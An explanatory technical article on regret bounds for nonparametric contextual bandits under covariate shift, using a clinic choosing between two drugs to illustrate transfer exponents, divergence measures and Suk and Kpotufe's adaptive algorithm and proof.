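# Covariate-shift regret bounds for bandits as a model of how AI systems degrade after deployment

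## Contextual bandits, regret and covariate shift

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of a system that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. In each round, the system observes a situation, picks one of a fixed set of actions and learns how well that action worked, but not how well the others would have worked. The original motivation was allocating treatments in clinical trials (Rigollet and Zeevi, *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates*, 2010), and publishers now face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show.

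Most of the theory assumes that situations keep coming from one fixed distribution. In practice, a system often learns on one distribution and then meets another, as when doctors extend a trial to a new population. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2020) bounds the losses after one kind of change, covariate shift. The bound varies smoothly between the case where past experience is fully useful and the case where it is no use at all. Whether it can forecast how AI systems degrade after deployment depends on what it measures and what it assumes.

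### A clinic with two treatments

Suppose a clinic treats an infection with one of two drugs, A or B, and a computer system recommends which one to use. Before each recommendation, the system observes a context, or covariate, written X. Here X is the patient's age, rescaled so that 0 means 20 years and 1 means 90. The drugs are the arms, and in general there are K arms. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers within a month and 0 otherwise.

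The reward function gives the expected reward of each arm in each context. Let the true recovery chances be

f_A(x) = 0.7 − 0.4x and f_B(x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

Drug A works better for younger patients and drug B for older ones, and they work equally well at age 55 (x = 0.5). The system starts without this information and has to learn it from outcomes, but it observes the effect of only one drug for each patient.

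Regret is the expected reward that the system loses against an oracle that always plays the best arm for the context:

regret = sum over rounds t of [ max_i f_i(X_t) − f_chosen(X_t) ].

If the system gives drug A to a patient aged 83 (x = 0.9), the chance of recovery is 0.34. With drug B it would have been 0.58, so the round adds 0.24 to the total regret. A round in which the patient gets the better drug adds nothing, even if the patient doesn't recover. The per-round regret is the total divided by the number of rounds.

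Regret is different from a fall in performance. If the clinic's patients are spread evenly over all ages, a perfect system cures 57.5% of them. If the patients are then mostly about 55, it cures about 50%. Fewer patients recover because the new ones are harder to cure with either drug, but regret is still zero. A bound on regret covers only the part of a decline that better choices could have avoided.

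The source distribution P applies to the n_P rounds before the change, and the target distribution Q applies to the n_Q rounds after it. Suk and Kpotufe count regret only over the n_Q target rounds, although the system has been learning since the first round and its earlier choices still affect what it knows. When the reward function can also change, so that f becomes f_t, the loss in each round is measured against the best arm at that time. The sum of these losses is the dynamic regret, which *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2023) uses for changing rewards.

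### Smoothness, margin and dimension

Nobody can learn an arbitrary reward function. If the outcome at age 61 carried no information about age 62, regret could stay close to its maximum for ever. The theory here is nonparametric, meaning that it does not restrict the reward function to a family such as straight lines, but it does require some smoothness. The Lipschitz condition says that nearby contexts have similar expected rewards:

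|f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ for every arm i,

where λ is a constant. Both drugs in the clinic satisfy it with λ = 1. A drug that is safe up to some exact age and lethal the day after would not satisfy it for any λ.

The margin condition concerns near-ties. Write f_(1)(x) and f_(2)(x) for the highest and second-highest expected rewards at x. The condition requires, for all small δ,

Q( 0 < f_(1)(X) − f_(2)(X) ≤ δ ) ≤ C·δ^α.

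Under this condition, the share of patients whose two best drugs differ by less than δ shrinks at least as fast as δ^α. A larger margin exponent α makes the problem easier, while α = 0 imposes no restriction because it always holds. Exact ties are excluded, since choosing either drug then adds no regret. In the clinic, the gap between the drugs is 0.6·|x − 0.5|. If ages are spread evenly, the share of patients with a gap below δ is about 3.3δ, so α = 1.

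Smoothness limits the margin, because a gap that can only grow slowly must be small near the crossing point. Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *The multi-armed bandit problem with covariates*, show that for Lipschitz rewards and contexts spread over the whole space, α can exceed the dimension only if each arm is either best everywhere or best nowhere. The margin also depends on which patients arrive. An influx of patients around 55 makes the clinic's problem harder even though neither drug has changed, which is why Suk and Kpotufe state the margin condition for the target distribution and need none for the source.

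The box dimension d describes how much of the feature space the target contexts occupy. If the space of all recorded features is divided into cells of side r, target contexts can fall into at most a constant times r^(−d) of those cells, for every r. This dimension can be far smaller than the number of features. For example, if a clinic records ten blood values that all depend only on age, its patients lie along a curve and d = 1.

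### How fast regret falls when nothing shifts

To derive the standard regret rate for a fixed distribution, we divide the context space into cells of side r and treat each cell as a separate small bandit problem. In each cell, the system tries the arms in turn and drops an arm once it is clearly worse than another.

1. There are about r^(−d) cells, so after n rounds a typical cell has received about n·r^d patients.
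2. The average reward of an arm in a cell carries a random error of order 1/√(n·r^d), ignoring constants and the number of arms. Smaller cells make this error larger.
3. The average also mixes patients who differ, and by the Lipschitz condition this adds a bias of order r. Larger cells make the bias larger.
4. The total is smallest, up to constants, where the two errors match. Setting r = 1/√(n·r^d) gives r^(2+d) = 1/n, so r = n^(−1/(2+d)).
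5. An arm that trails by much more than r has by now been dropped. Whatever arm the system still plays costs at most a few times r.

The per-round regret therefore falls like n^(−1/(2+d)). Averaging in the earlier and worse rounds changes only the constant.

After 8,000 patients, the clinic's best cell width is 8,000^(−1/3) = 1/20, or three and a half years of age. Each cell holds 400 patients, 200 for each drug if the system is still trying both, and the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 0.05, which equals the cell width. The error would be 0.11 with 100 cells and 0.02 with four. But with four cells, each would span about 17 years of age, and the smoothness condition would allow rewards to vary by 0.25 within it.

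Per-round regret falls slowly mostly because of the dimension, d. Halving it takes 2^(2+d) times as many rounds, which is 8 times as many with one dimension, 128 with five and 4,096 with ten.

A wide margin lowers regret, because a cell adds regret only if the best arms are nearly tied there. Such near-ties occur for a share r^α of contexts, so the loss of order r shrinks to r^(1+α) and the per-round regret to n^(−(1+α)/(2+d)). For the clinic this is n^(−2/3), so halving the per-round regret takes about three times as many patients, compared with eight times as many at the margin-free rate.

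Rigollet and Zeevi proved this rate for two arms and α up to 1, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, which makes it the minimax rate. In their hard case, one arm has a reward of 1/2 everywhere, and the other is slightly better or slightly worse in each of many cells. The difference is slightly too small to detect from the visits a cell gets, and because there is no pattern from cell to cell, nothing learned in one cell helps in another.

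Perchet and Rigollet extended the upper bound to K arms and every α. Their algorithm keeps cells large where one arm is clearly better and splits them only where the arms are hard to tell apart. Surprisingly, they also found that with two arms, partial feedback does not worsen the rate. A system that saw the effect of both drugs on every patient would still have the same exponent in its regret rate, since the main difficulty is estimating a smooth function from scattered points.

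Both of these papers assume that contexts are spread almost evenly, so each cell gets visits roughly in proportion to its size. Suk and Kpotufe drop that assumption because a realistic shift may leave some regions nearly empty. Without it, the rate slows to n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+d)), which is again the best possible for the wider class of problems. The two rates agree at α = 0, but at α = 1 and d = 1 the exponent drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

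### Covariate shift and reward shift

Now let the clinic sign a contract with several nursing homes, so that nearly all its new patients are over 76. At any given age each drug works as well as it did before. This is covariate shift: the distribution of contexts changes and the distribution of rewards given the context does not. In symbols, with Y for the rewards,

P_X ≠ Q_X but P_(Y|X) = Q_(Y|X).

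What the system has learned remains true, but it may have learned very little about the patients who now come. If only 160 of the first 8,000 patients were over 76, spread evenly over four cells, each cell has 40 patients and the standard error of the difference between the drugs is about 0.16. The true gap at these ages is between 0.18 and 0.30, so the system may still be giving some of these patients the wrong drug. It needs another 1,440 elderly patients to bring these cells up to 400 each. The old experience is less useful the more thinly the old contexts covered the new ones, and the transfer exponent measures how thin that coverage was.

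In reward shift, the reverse case, the same sort of patients keep coming, but the distribution of rewards given the context changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients who become resistant to a drug with continued use. Past experience is then partly wrong, and more of it can make decisions worse. Suk and Kpotufe state that their algorithm cannot detect when a discarded arm becomes the best one.

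Names for these shifts vary between fields. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, calls reward shift *posterior drift*. The term *concept drift* is less reliable. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for reward shift alone, while the literature on data streams often uses it for any change and then separates "real" drift (reward shift) from "virtual" drift (covariate shift).

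Whether a change is covariate shift or a change in the link between context and reward depends on what the system records. Barboza and colleagues describe a hospital that doesn't record how severe a disease is. A change in the mix of severe and mild cases can then alter the observed link between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment affects each kind of patient as before.

The same can happen in the clinic. Suppose that at age 83 drug B cures 70% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, while drug A cures 20% and 55%. If 60% of cases are mild, the average cure rates are 0.58 for B and 0.34 for A, as before. If the mild share falls to 20%, they become 0.46 and 0.48, so A is now better on average for 83-year-olds. This is a reward shift for a system that sees only age, although a doctor who knows the severity would recognize it as a change in the mix of patients.

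Recording severity would turn it back into covariate shift. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) recommends this remedy in general, including whatever drives the change in the context. But more features can slow learning, perhaps a great deal given the exponent 1/(2+d).

### Three assumptions inside "stationarity"

Papers in this field often speak of a stationary environment as if it were a single condition. The stationarity assumption behind the covariate-shift bound has three parts:

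- rewards given the context are fixed;
- within a phase, contexts are independent draws from one distribution;
- the shift does not depend on what the system does.

Any one of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold. For example, drug resistance that spreads from elsewhere violates only the assumption that rewards are fixed. The 2023 paper by Suk and Kpotufe studies roughly this situation. Rewards may change in every round, but the distribution of contexts stays constant and the sequence of changes is set before the first round.

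Contexts are not independent draws if, say, a referral office chooses the order in which it sends patients. Slivkins assumes fixed rewards but lets an oblivious adversary, one who fixes the whole sequence in advance, choose the contexts. His one-dimensional bound still gives a per-round regret of order n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the basic rate does not need random contexts. The faster margin rates do depend on random contexts, because the share of patients near a tie means little when someone is choosing the patients.

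*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) separates shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by a deployed model. For example, a triage system may cause covariate shift by changing which patients arrive while the relation between their symptoms and their conditions stays the same. A model that predicts hospital readmissions can change two parts of the data distribution at once. If a high-risk score leads staff to intervene and the patient stays well, the old relation between features and outcome no longer holds.

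Even without such feedback, real applications are only "near-stationary" for a while, and Slivkins suggests estimating for how long. His example is a news site with 100 visitors a second and an environment that stays stable for about a week. At a click rate of 2%, the site gets more than a million clicks in a week, which is ample for choosing among four topics using three features. A clinic that sees ten patients a day would need over two years to reach the 8,000 patients in the earlier example, and each drug's effectiveness would have to stay the same throughout.

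## Measuring how far deployment contexts lie from training contexts

Once the nursing-home patients start to arrive, the value of the clinic's old records depends on how many earlier patients resembled each new one. The groups' average ages are a poor measure of this. The two groups have to be compared within age ranges, down to the narrow bands in which the system averages outcomes.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, introduced the transfer exponent for this purpose in classification, and Suk and Kpotufe adapted it to bandits. A number γ ≥ 0 is a transfer exponent from P to Q if there is a constant C > 0 such that

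P(B) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(B) for every ball B of diameter r, with 0 < r ≤ 1.

P(B) and Q(B) are the shares of source and target contexts that fall in B. The distance between two contexts is their largest difference in any one feature, so a "ball" is an interval of length r for one feature, a square for two and a cube for three.

With γ = 0, the source share of a neighbourhood is at least a fixed fraction of its target share, however small the neighbourhood. Each time the diameter halves, this guaranteed fraction halves if γ = 1 and falls to a quarter of its previous value if γ = 2. A larger γ makes the condition weaker, so the relevant exponent is the smallest one for which it holds. Every pair of distributions satisfies the condition with γ = ∞, because it then requires only that P(B) ≥ 0.

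### From good coverage to none

The mildest case is a bounded density ratio. If contexts are everywhere at most b times as dense under Q as under P, then Q(B) ≤ b·P(B) for every ball B, so γ = 0 and C = 1/b. In the nursing-home contract, for example, only 2% of the earlier patients were over 76. If all the new patients are over 76, and both groups are spread evenly above that age, then b = 50.

Kpotufe and Martinet then let the ratio grow without limit. The target is uniform on [−1, 1] and the source density is proportional to |x|^γ, so source contexts become ever rarer towards 0. The full density is ((γ+1)/2)·|x|^γ, and for an interval B of length r centred at 0,

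Q(B) = r/2,

P(B) = 2 ∫ from 0 to r/2 of ((γ+1)/2)·x^γ dx = (r/2)^(γ+1),

P(B)/Q(B) = (r/2)^γ = 2^(−γ)·r^γ.

Any other interval of the same length has more source mass. The condition therefore holds everywhere with C = 2^(−γ), and no smaller exponent satisfies it.

The same thing happens in the clinic if its original patients become scarcer towards age 90. If the source density is 3(1 − x)² and the new patients are spread evenly over all ages, the oldest band of width r has a share r³ of the original patients and r of the new ones, so γ = 2. With 8,000 original patients and bands of three and a half years, the oldest band holds one patient, and the next two hold 7 and 19. An even spread would put 400 in each band, but the count reaches about 400 only at around age 50.

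The exponent can also be finite when the target has no density relative to the source. Suppose the clinic records age and the number of days since symptoms began, and its old patients varied in both. A screening programme now sends only patients on their first day, so the new contexts lie on a line inside a square. A small square of side r centred on that line contains a share of the source of order r² and a share of the target of order r, so γ = 1. In general, if the source has dimension d_P and the target lies on a set of lower dimension d inside it, γ = d_P − d. Smoothness makes old patients informative if they came within a few hours of the same point after symptoms began, as many did, even if none matched a new patient exactly.

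The exponent γ is infinite if some target contexts lie where the source has none, or if the source density vanishes faster than any power, as exp(−1/|x|) does near 0. Kpotufe and Martinet also list two well-separated Gaussians as an example of an infinite exponent. With variances of 1 and means of 0 and m, the density ratio is exp(mx − m²/2), which grows without limit as x increases, so even a small difference in means makes γ infinite on the whole line.

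However, Suk and Kpotufe assume that contexts lie in a bounded box. If we cut both Gaussians off at some distant point, the ratio has a maximum and γ drops from infinity to 0, although hardly any patient has changed. All the difficulty is now in C. For m = 4, the ratio at the target's own mean is e^8, or about 3,000, so 8,000 source rounds are worth about three target rounds there. (For contexts without bounds, Zamolodtchikov replaces the exponent with a transfer function, the average of p(X)^(−γ) over target contexts, where p is the source density.)

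A positive γ slows learning in the same way as extra dimensions. In the worst-covered place, a cell of side r receives about n_P·r^(d+γ) source contexts, compared with n_P·r^d without a shift. For classification with Lipschitz probabilities and no margin condition, Kpotufe and Martinet show that the error from source data alone falls like n_P^(−1/(2+d+γ)). No classifier can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if P and Q are known exactly, so collecting more contexts without outcomes would not help. For the clinic with thinning ages, where d = 1 and γ = 2, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, compared with 8 times without a shift.

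### Why direction matters

A clinic that has treated patients of all ages has γ = 0 when it moves to nursing homes. A clinic that has treated only nursing-home patients and then opens to everyone has γ = ∞, because it has never seen a young patient. Likewise, source contexts that fill a square cover a line inside it, but source contexts on the line do not cover the square. A distance in the mathematical sense is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) raises this objection to several popular measures, including the Wasserstein distance.

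Much of the older theory uses variants of total variation, which take the largest difference in mass over some family of sets:

div(P, Q) = sup over sets A in the family of |Q(A) − P(A)|.

The family that defines the divergence usually comes from the classifiers under consideration, for example all half-spaces. A typical guarantee bounds the error by a term that shrinks to zero with more data plus a multiple of the divergence. If the divergence is large, the bound is too loose to be useful, however much data is collected.

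Kpotufe and Martinet's counterexample is a source spread uniformly over a cube and a target spread uniformly over a plane through it. If the plane cuts the cube in half, the half-space on one side, including the plane, contains all of the target and half of the source, so the divergence is at least 1/2. But a small cube of side r centred on the plane has source mass r³ and target mass r², so γ = 1. Transfer works here because a learner only needs enough source points close to each target point. The source points far from the plane make the divergence large without making transfer harder.

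Hanneke and Kpotufe give an even simpler example. The source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the task is to find a threshold at 1/2. Half of the source data fall in the target range, so a learner using source data finds the threshold at the same rate as one using target data, up to a constant factor of 2. The divergence is nevertheless 1/4, and approaches 1/2 as the true threshold moves towards 0.

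Total variation can be a better guide than γ when the source misses only a small part of the target. Suppose 99% of new patients follow the old distribution and 1% come from an age group that the clinic has never treated. The total variation is 0.01, which fairly reflects that nearly all decisions are unaffected, while γ is infinite. Kpotufe and Martinet handle such cases by adding a separate term to their bound for the part of the target that the source does not cover.

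### Averages in place of the worst point

The transfer exponent γ and the maximum density ratio both depend on the worst-covered neighbourhood, whereas other measures average over the target. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the target average of the logarithm of the density ratio. It equals γ − ln(1 + γ) for the |x|^γ source, or 0.90 when γ = 2, and m²/2 for the two Gaussians on the whole line. Kpotufe and Martinet observe that the KL divergence stays small when γ is small in their examples with a density ratio, but they leave the exact relation open. The KL divergence can be finite even when γ is infinite, as it is for the two Gaussians.

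Work on kernel regression also relies on the density ratio, usually called the likelihood ratio. Kernel ridge regression fits a function from a smooth class while penalizing roughness. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) prove in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* that, when the ratio is bounded, kernel ridge regression with a carefully chosen penalty achieves the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. They also treat unbounded ratios with a finite second moment, which is the source average of the squared ratio. For the Gaussians this moment is e^(m²), so the condition holds even though γ is infinite. It fails for Gaussians with the same mean if the target's variance is at least twice the source's. *Lecture 3*, a set of Columbia University slides, cites a 2023 result by Wang for unbounded ratios. The result uses pseudo-labelling, in which one fitted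 model supplies the missing outcomes for target contexts.

Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over the target and still avoid the density ratio. Their measure is

ρ_h(P, Q) = ∫ 1/P(B(x, h)) dQ(x),

where B(x, h) is the ball of radius h around x. About n_P·P(B(x, h)) source contexts fall near x, so ρ_h/n_P is the typical variance of a local average at a target context. For Lipschitz functions the squared error is then at most a constant times h² + ρ_h/n_P, the same trade-off as with the clinic's cell width. If ρ_h grows like h^(−a) as h shrinks, a is an integrated transfer exponent. Without any shift it normally equals the dimension, and under a shift it is at most γ + d.

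In the clinic where patients become scarcer with age, the worst band holds one patient. The average of 1/count across all twenty bands is about 0.064, as if each band held about 16 patients. Pathak and colleagues analyse the mirror image of this case, with a source density proportional to x^κ on [0, 1]. For κ = 2, their formulas give a squared error of order n^(−1/2), while a bound based on the transfer exponent alone gives the slower rate n^(−2/5). They also show that the slower rate is the true one for some source-target pairs with exponent γ, so the gap disappears in the worst case.

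The table compares the measures in five cases. The second row requires κ > 1.

| Case | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Second moment of ratio | Transfer exponent | Integrated exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most b | at most b | at most ln b | at most b | 0 | at most d |
| Uniform target on [−1, 1], source density proportional to \|x\|^κ | infinite | κ − ln(1 + κ) | infinite | κ | κ |
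| Source fills a cube, target lies on a plane through it | does not exist | infinite | does not exist | 1 | 3 |
| Gaussians on the whole line, variance 1, means m apart | infinite | m²/2 | e^(m²) | infinite | infinite |
| Some target contexts outside the source's range | does not exist | infinite | does not exist | infinite | infinite |

Only the measures based on balls remain finite for the plane in the cube. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, explain that a ball of positive size has a mass whether or not a density ratio exists in the limit. They also find that the right measure depends on how a model forms its neighbourhoods. A single tree that splits the space at random tends to produce very small cells, which may contain too few source points after a severe shift. A large enough ensemble of such trees uses more source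 points and can reach the minimax rate. More severe shifts need larger ensembles.

### What the exponent leaves out

The nursing-home contract has γ = 0, the mildest value, even though the old records include few patients over 76. Only the constant, C = 1/50, reflects that shortage. For bounded density ratios, Pathak and colleagues put the effective sample size at n_P/b + n_Q. The old records are therefore worth 8,000/50 = 160 target patients, which equals the number of patients over 76 in those records.

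Constants can become very small when there are many features. Suppose the old contexts are uniform over ten independent features and the new ones lie in the upper half of each. Each feature alone has a density ratio of 2, but only one old context in 1,024 falls in the new region, and the exponent γ is still 0. Conversely, because γ describes what happens as r shrinks to zero, it can be large when old contexts are sparse only in a region too small to matter at any realistic sample size. This also makes γ difficult to estimate from recorded contexts.

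The size of the region where the source is thin also matters. *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (Galbraith and Kpotufe, 2023) compares two sources for a target that is uniform on a square. One source thins out towards a single point and the other towards a whole line. Both have a transfer exponent of 3, but the paper's aggregate transfer exponent is 3 for the point and 4 for the line. The aggregate exponent is computed from the sum of Q(E)/P(E) over the cells E of a grid, and for regular distributions it equals the integrated exponent. In simulations with 1,000 source and 100 target examples, the aggregate exponent separated easy transfers from hard ones among distributions with the same transfer exponent.

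Regret also depends on how much the arms differ where coverage is thin. In the clinic with thinning ages, the oldest patients are the rarest, but drug B is clearly better for them. A single band covering everyone over about 72 would hold 125 patients. The average difference between the drugs in that band is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the system would probably choose correctly. If the source density were instead 12(x − 0.5)², the thin spot would be at age 55. The exponent would still be 2, and the thinnest band would still hold one patient. But the drugs are nearly tied around that age, and the system would need hundreds of patients to detect differences of a few percentage points. A wrong choice there adds little regret per patient, though it may persist for a long time.

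For classification, Galbraith and Kpotufe measure coverage only near the decision boundary. In their example, the source density is proportional to x^γ, the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the boundary is at 1/2, far from the region near 0 where source data are sparse. Ignoring logarithms, the usual aggregate exponent gives an error of order n_P^(−2/(3+γ)), while the local version gives n_P^(−1/2). The faster rate applies only once n_P/log n_P exceeds 4^γ, which is 16 for γ = 2 but about a million for γ = 10.

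A system can still succeed when the exponent γ is infinite, because γ describes only what can be learned from neighbours. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a source and a target on the surfaces of two concentric spheres of different sizes, with a flat boundary through the centre. No source point is near any target point, so γ is infinite. But a learner restricted to flat boundaries through the centre can transfer what it has learned without loss. The exponent they define for a fixed class of classifiers equals 1 in this case, which means source data are as good as target data up to a constant. *Help Me Help You* (2024) derives the same value for a bounded density ratio, with the largest ratio as the constant. Such extrapolation depends on the assumed structure being true of the new contexts, which source data alone cannot establish.

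Finally, the exponent depends only on the contexts, not on which arms the system played in them. If doctors had given drug A to all 160 elderly patients, the records would contain nothing about drug B at that age, but γ would still be 0. An algorithm can use its past data only if it kept trying both drugs wherever it still had little evidence.

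## An algorithm that adapts to an unannounced shift

Suk and Kpotufe's Algorithm 1 keeps exploring wherever it has little data. It runs the same few steps in every round and never tests whether a shift has happened.

### The rule, line by line

The operator supplies the list of K arms, an upper bound λ ≥ 1 on the Lipschitz constant, and a small number δ that limits the probability of misleading estimates. The algorithm uses a tree of nested cells. The top cell has side length 1 and contains every possible context. Each cell splits into cells half as long on each side, so the side lengths are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In the clinic, the top cell covers ages 20 to 90, and the two cells below it meet at age 55.

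For the first 8K·log(K/δ) rounds, the algorithm plays arms at random. After that, it does the following for each new context X_t:

1. For every side r, count the earlier contexts in the cell of side r that contains X_t. Call this count n_r.
2. Choose the smallest cell for which r ≥ √(8K·log(K/δ)/n_r).
3. Remove any arm that the algorithm has already discarded in a larger cell around this one.
4. For each remaining arm, average the rewards from its earlier plays in the chosen cell.
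5. Discard every arm whose average is more than 8λr below the highest average.
6. Play one of the remaining arms at random, with equal probabilities.

Step 2 balances random error (the square root) against bias (r), as in the derivation for a fixed distribution. Halving a cell's side quadruples the number of contexts required, but a smaller cell can't hold more contexts than the larger cell that contains it. The algorithm therefore moves down the tree until the next cell would hold too few.

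Earlier work contains most of these ingredients. Kpotufe showed how to stop splitting cells at a good size without knowing the dimension of the data in *Escaping the curse of dimensionality with a tree-based regressor* (2009). *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (2009), by Slivkins, uses a similar threshold: a ball of radius r needs at least 1/r² plays before the algorithm creates smaller balls inside it. Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm discards arms much as Perchet and Rigollet's successive elimination does. Successive elimination plays the remaining arms in turn, while Suk and Kpotufe choose among them at random for simplicity and note that a fixed rotation should also work.

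### Two patients

The stated constants are very cautious, so this example on the clinic's scale uses simpler thresholds. A cell qualifies once it holds 1/r² earlier contexts, which is Suk and Kpotufe's informal summary of the rule, and a drug drops out when it trails by more than 3r. With two drugs, the standard error of the difference between them is then at most about r.

Of the 8,000 patients who came before the nursing-home contract, only 160 were over 76. The table shows how many of the 8,000 fall in each cell around a 27-year-old and around an 83-year-old, assuming ages were evenly spread on each side of 76.

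| Side of cell | Contexts needed | Cell around age 27 | Cell around age 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4,900 | 3,100 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 2,450 | 650 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1,225 | 100 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 612 | 50 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 306 | 25 |

For the 27-year-old, the algorithm uses the cell of side 1/16, which covers ages 24 to 29. In that cell, drug A cures about 24 percentage points more patients than drug B, with a standard error of 4 points. The threshold for discarding a drug is 3/16, or about 19 points, so the algorithm has probably discarded drug B already. The patient gets drug A, which adds nothing to the regret.

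For the 83-year-old, the smallest cell that qualifies has side 1/8 and covers ages 81 to 90. Drug B leads there by about 26 points, with a standard error of 10, but the threshold for dropping drug A is 38. The algorithm therefore keeps both drugs and in effect chooses between them with equal probability. Its expected regret for this patient is 0.12, half the difference between the drugs at that age.

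Once the contract starts, every new patient is over 76. The cell of side 1/16 around age 83 already holds 50 patients and receives about 31% of the new ones, so it reaches 256 after roughly 660 arrivals. The threshold then falls to 19 points, below the true difference of 24, and the algorithm will probably discard drug A there soon afterwards. The 50 old patients count towards the 256 exactly as the new ones do. A 27-year-old would still get drug A, because nothing has changed for patients of that age.

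### Why it needs no warning

Somebody who knew everything about the shift could calculate one good cell size for each round. Ignoring constants, the number of arms and logarithms, Suk and Kpotufe give this ideal side as

r* = min{ n_P^(−1/(2+α+d+γ)), (t − n_P)^(−1/(2+α+d)) }.

The formula requires the change point n_P, the transfer exponent γ, the margin exponent α and the dimension d. In practice an operator may know none of them. Algorithm 1 doesn't estimate them either, because what matters for the current patient is how many similar patients came before, and it can simply count those. The expected count is about

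n_P·P(cell) + (t − 1 − n_P)·Q(cell).

If the target contexts are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional set, the count is at least of order n_P·r^(d+γ) + (t − 1 − n_P)·r^d. A larger γ or d lowers the count, so the algorithm uses a larger cell.

The change point doesn't matter because the count includes contexts from both before and after it. Combining them is valid only under covariate shift, where an outcome from last year is as informative as one from yesterday.

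The algorithm chooses the cell without using the margin exponent α. When one arm is much better than the rest, the algorithm eliminates the others while the cells are still large. It keeps two nearly tied arms for longer, but choosing the worse one adds little regret. How often near-ties occur affects the total regret but not what the algorithm should do in any round.

A cell size tuned to the old distribution can be too wide or too narrow for the new one. Suppose the clinic records age and days since symptoms began, and its 8,000 patients fill the whole square. The usual formula, n^(−1/(2+d)), gives a side of about 0.11 for d = 2. Then the screening programme starts, and all new patients lie on a line. If the clinic keeps the old side, each cell on the line gets about 850 of the next 8,000 patients. The standard error falls to 0.03, but rewards can still vary by 0.11 within a cell, so the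 cells are too wide. If the patients instead start on the line and later fill the square, a clinic that keeps its old side of 1/20 has 400 cells with about 20 new patients each, and the standard error in most of them is 0.22.

### What it still has to know

The algorithm does require the smoothness constant of the rewards, λ, as an input. If λ is set too small, the bias within a cell may be larger than the algorithm allows for, and it may discard the best arm. A more general smoothness condition, the Hölder condition, replaces the distance ‖x − x′‖ with ‖x − x′‖^β, where a β below 1 allows sharper changes over short distances. Cai, Cai and Li (2022) point out in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* that Algorithm 1 covers only the Lipschitz case, β = 1.

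They also explain that this restriction is hard to remove because, in general, no algorithm can achieve the best rate for every β without knowing β. A reward function may look smooth at every scale the data can resolve and still have narrow bumps below that scale, so data alone can't show how far to trust an average. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming self-similarity, which means roughly that the rewards' behaviour at coarse scales reveals how rough they are at fine ones. Their algorithm then learns β, with a regret bound that is larger by a logarithmic factor. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) cites both the impossibility result and the self-similarity condition.

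A system can adapt to an unknown α without increasing its worst-case regret, apart from logarithmic factors, only if it can update often enough. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies systems that learn outcomes in a few batches, as in a clinical trial, with no shift in contexts. If the number of batches is fixed, not knowing α multiplies the worst-case regret by a power of the number of rounds T. For one feature, Lipschitz rewards and two batches, the paper's formulas give a factor of about T^0.24, or roughly 9 for 8,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms. This extra factor disappears, apart from logarithmic factors, once the number of batches reaches the order of log log T, which grows extremely slowly. Algorithm 1 avoids the problem by updating after every patient, but a clinic that waits a month for each outcome would not be running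 it as written.

### The proof in four steps

**Estimation error.** Suppose the algorithm has played an arm m times in a cell of side r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward of every arm is within

√(log(2K/δ)/m) + 2λr

of its expected reward at any context in the cell. The first term covers chance and the second covers bias. The complication is that the cell-size rule counts contexts, whereas this error depends on plays of a single arm. An arm could have few plays in a cell if the algorithm had already discarded it in smaller cells inside.

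Suk and Kpotufe show that this can't happen before the algorithm first uses the larger cell. A cell with half the side needs four times as many contexts, so the larger cell always qualifies first. At that point, with high probability, each remaining arm has been played at least n_r/(4K) times in the larger cell. This and the cell-size rule keep the total error below 4λr.

If two arms' estimates are each within 4λr of the truth, an arm whose estimate trails by more than 8λr is truly worse at every context in the cell, so the algorithm never discards the best arm for any context. A surviving arm's estimate trails by at most 8λr, and the two estimation errors can add up to another 8λr, so playing that arm adds at most 16λr of regret. Where the best arm's true lead is larger than 16λr, every worse arm is discarded and the regret is zero.

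**Comparison with the ideal cell size.** The chosen side r_t satisfies

r_t ≤ 2·min over r of [ √(8K·log(K/δ)/n_r) + λr ].

To see why, compare r_t with any other side r in the tree. If r is at least as large as r_t, the bias term alone is large enough. If r is smaller, it is at most r_t/2. The side r_t/2 failed the test in step 2, so its random error exceeded r_t/2, and a cell of side r has at least as much random error. The inequality therefore also holds for the ideal side r*, although the algorithm never computes it. All the unknown quantities enter the analysis at this step.

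**Integration over the margin.** Regret arises only where the best arm's lead is no larger than the error, and the margin condition limits how often this happens. The error varies because some cells are nearly empty, so the proof treats well-filled and thinly filled cells separately. The margin condition applies directly in well-filled cells. Thinly filled cells may have large errors, but few target contexts fall in them. If Q(cell) is the share of target contexts that fall in a cell, each occupied cell contributes Q(cell)·(1/Q(cell)) = 1 to the target average of 1/Q(cell). This average therefore equals the number of occupied cells, which is at most a constant times r^(−d).

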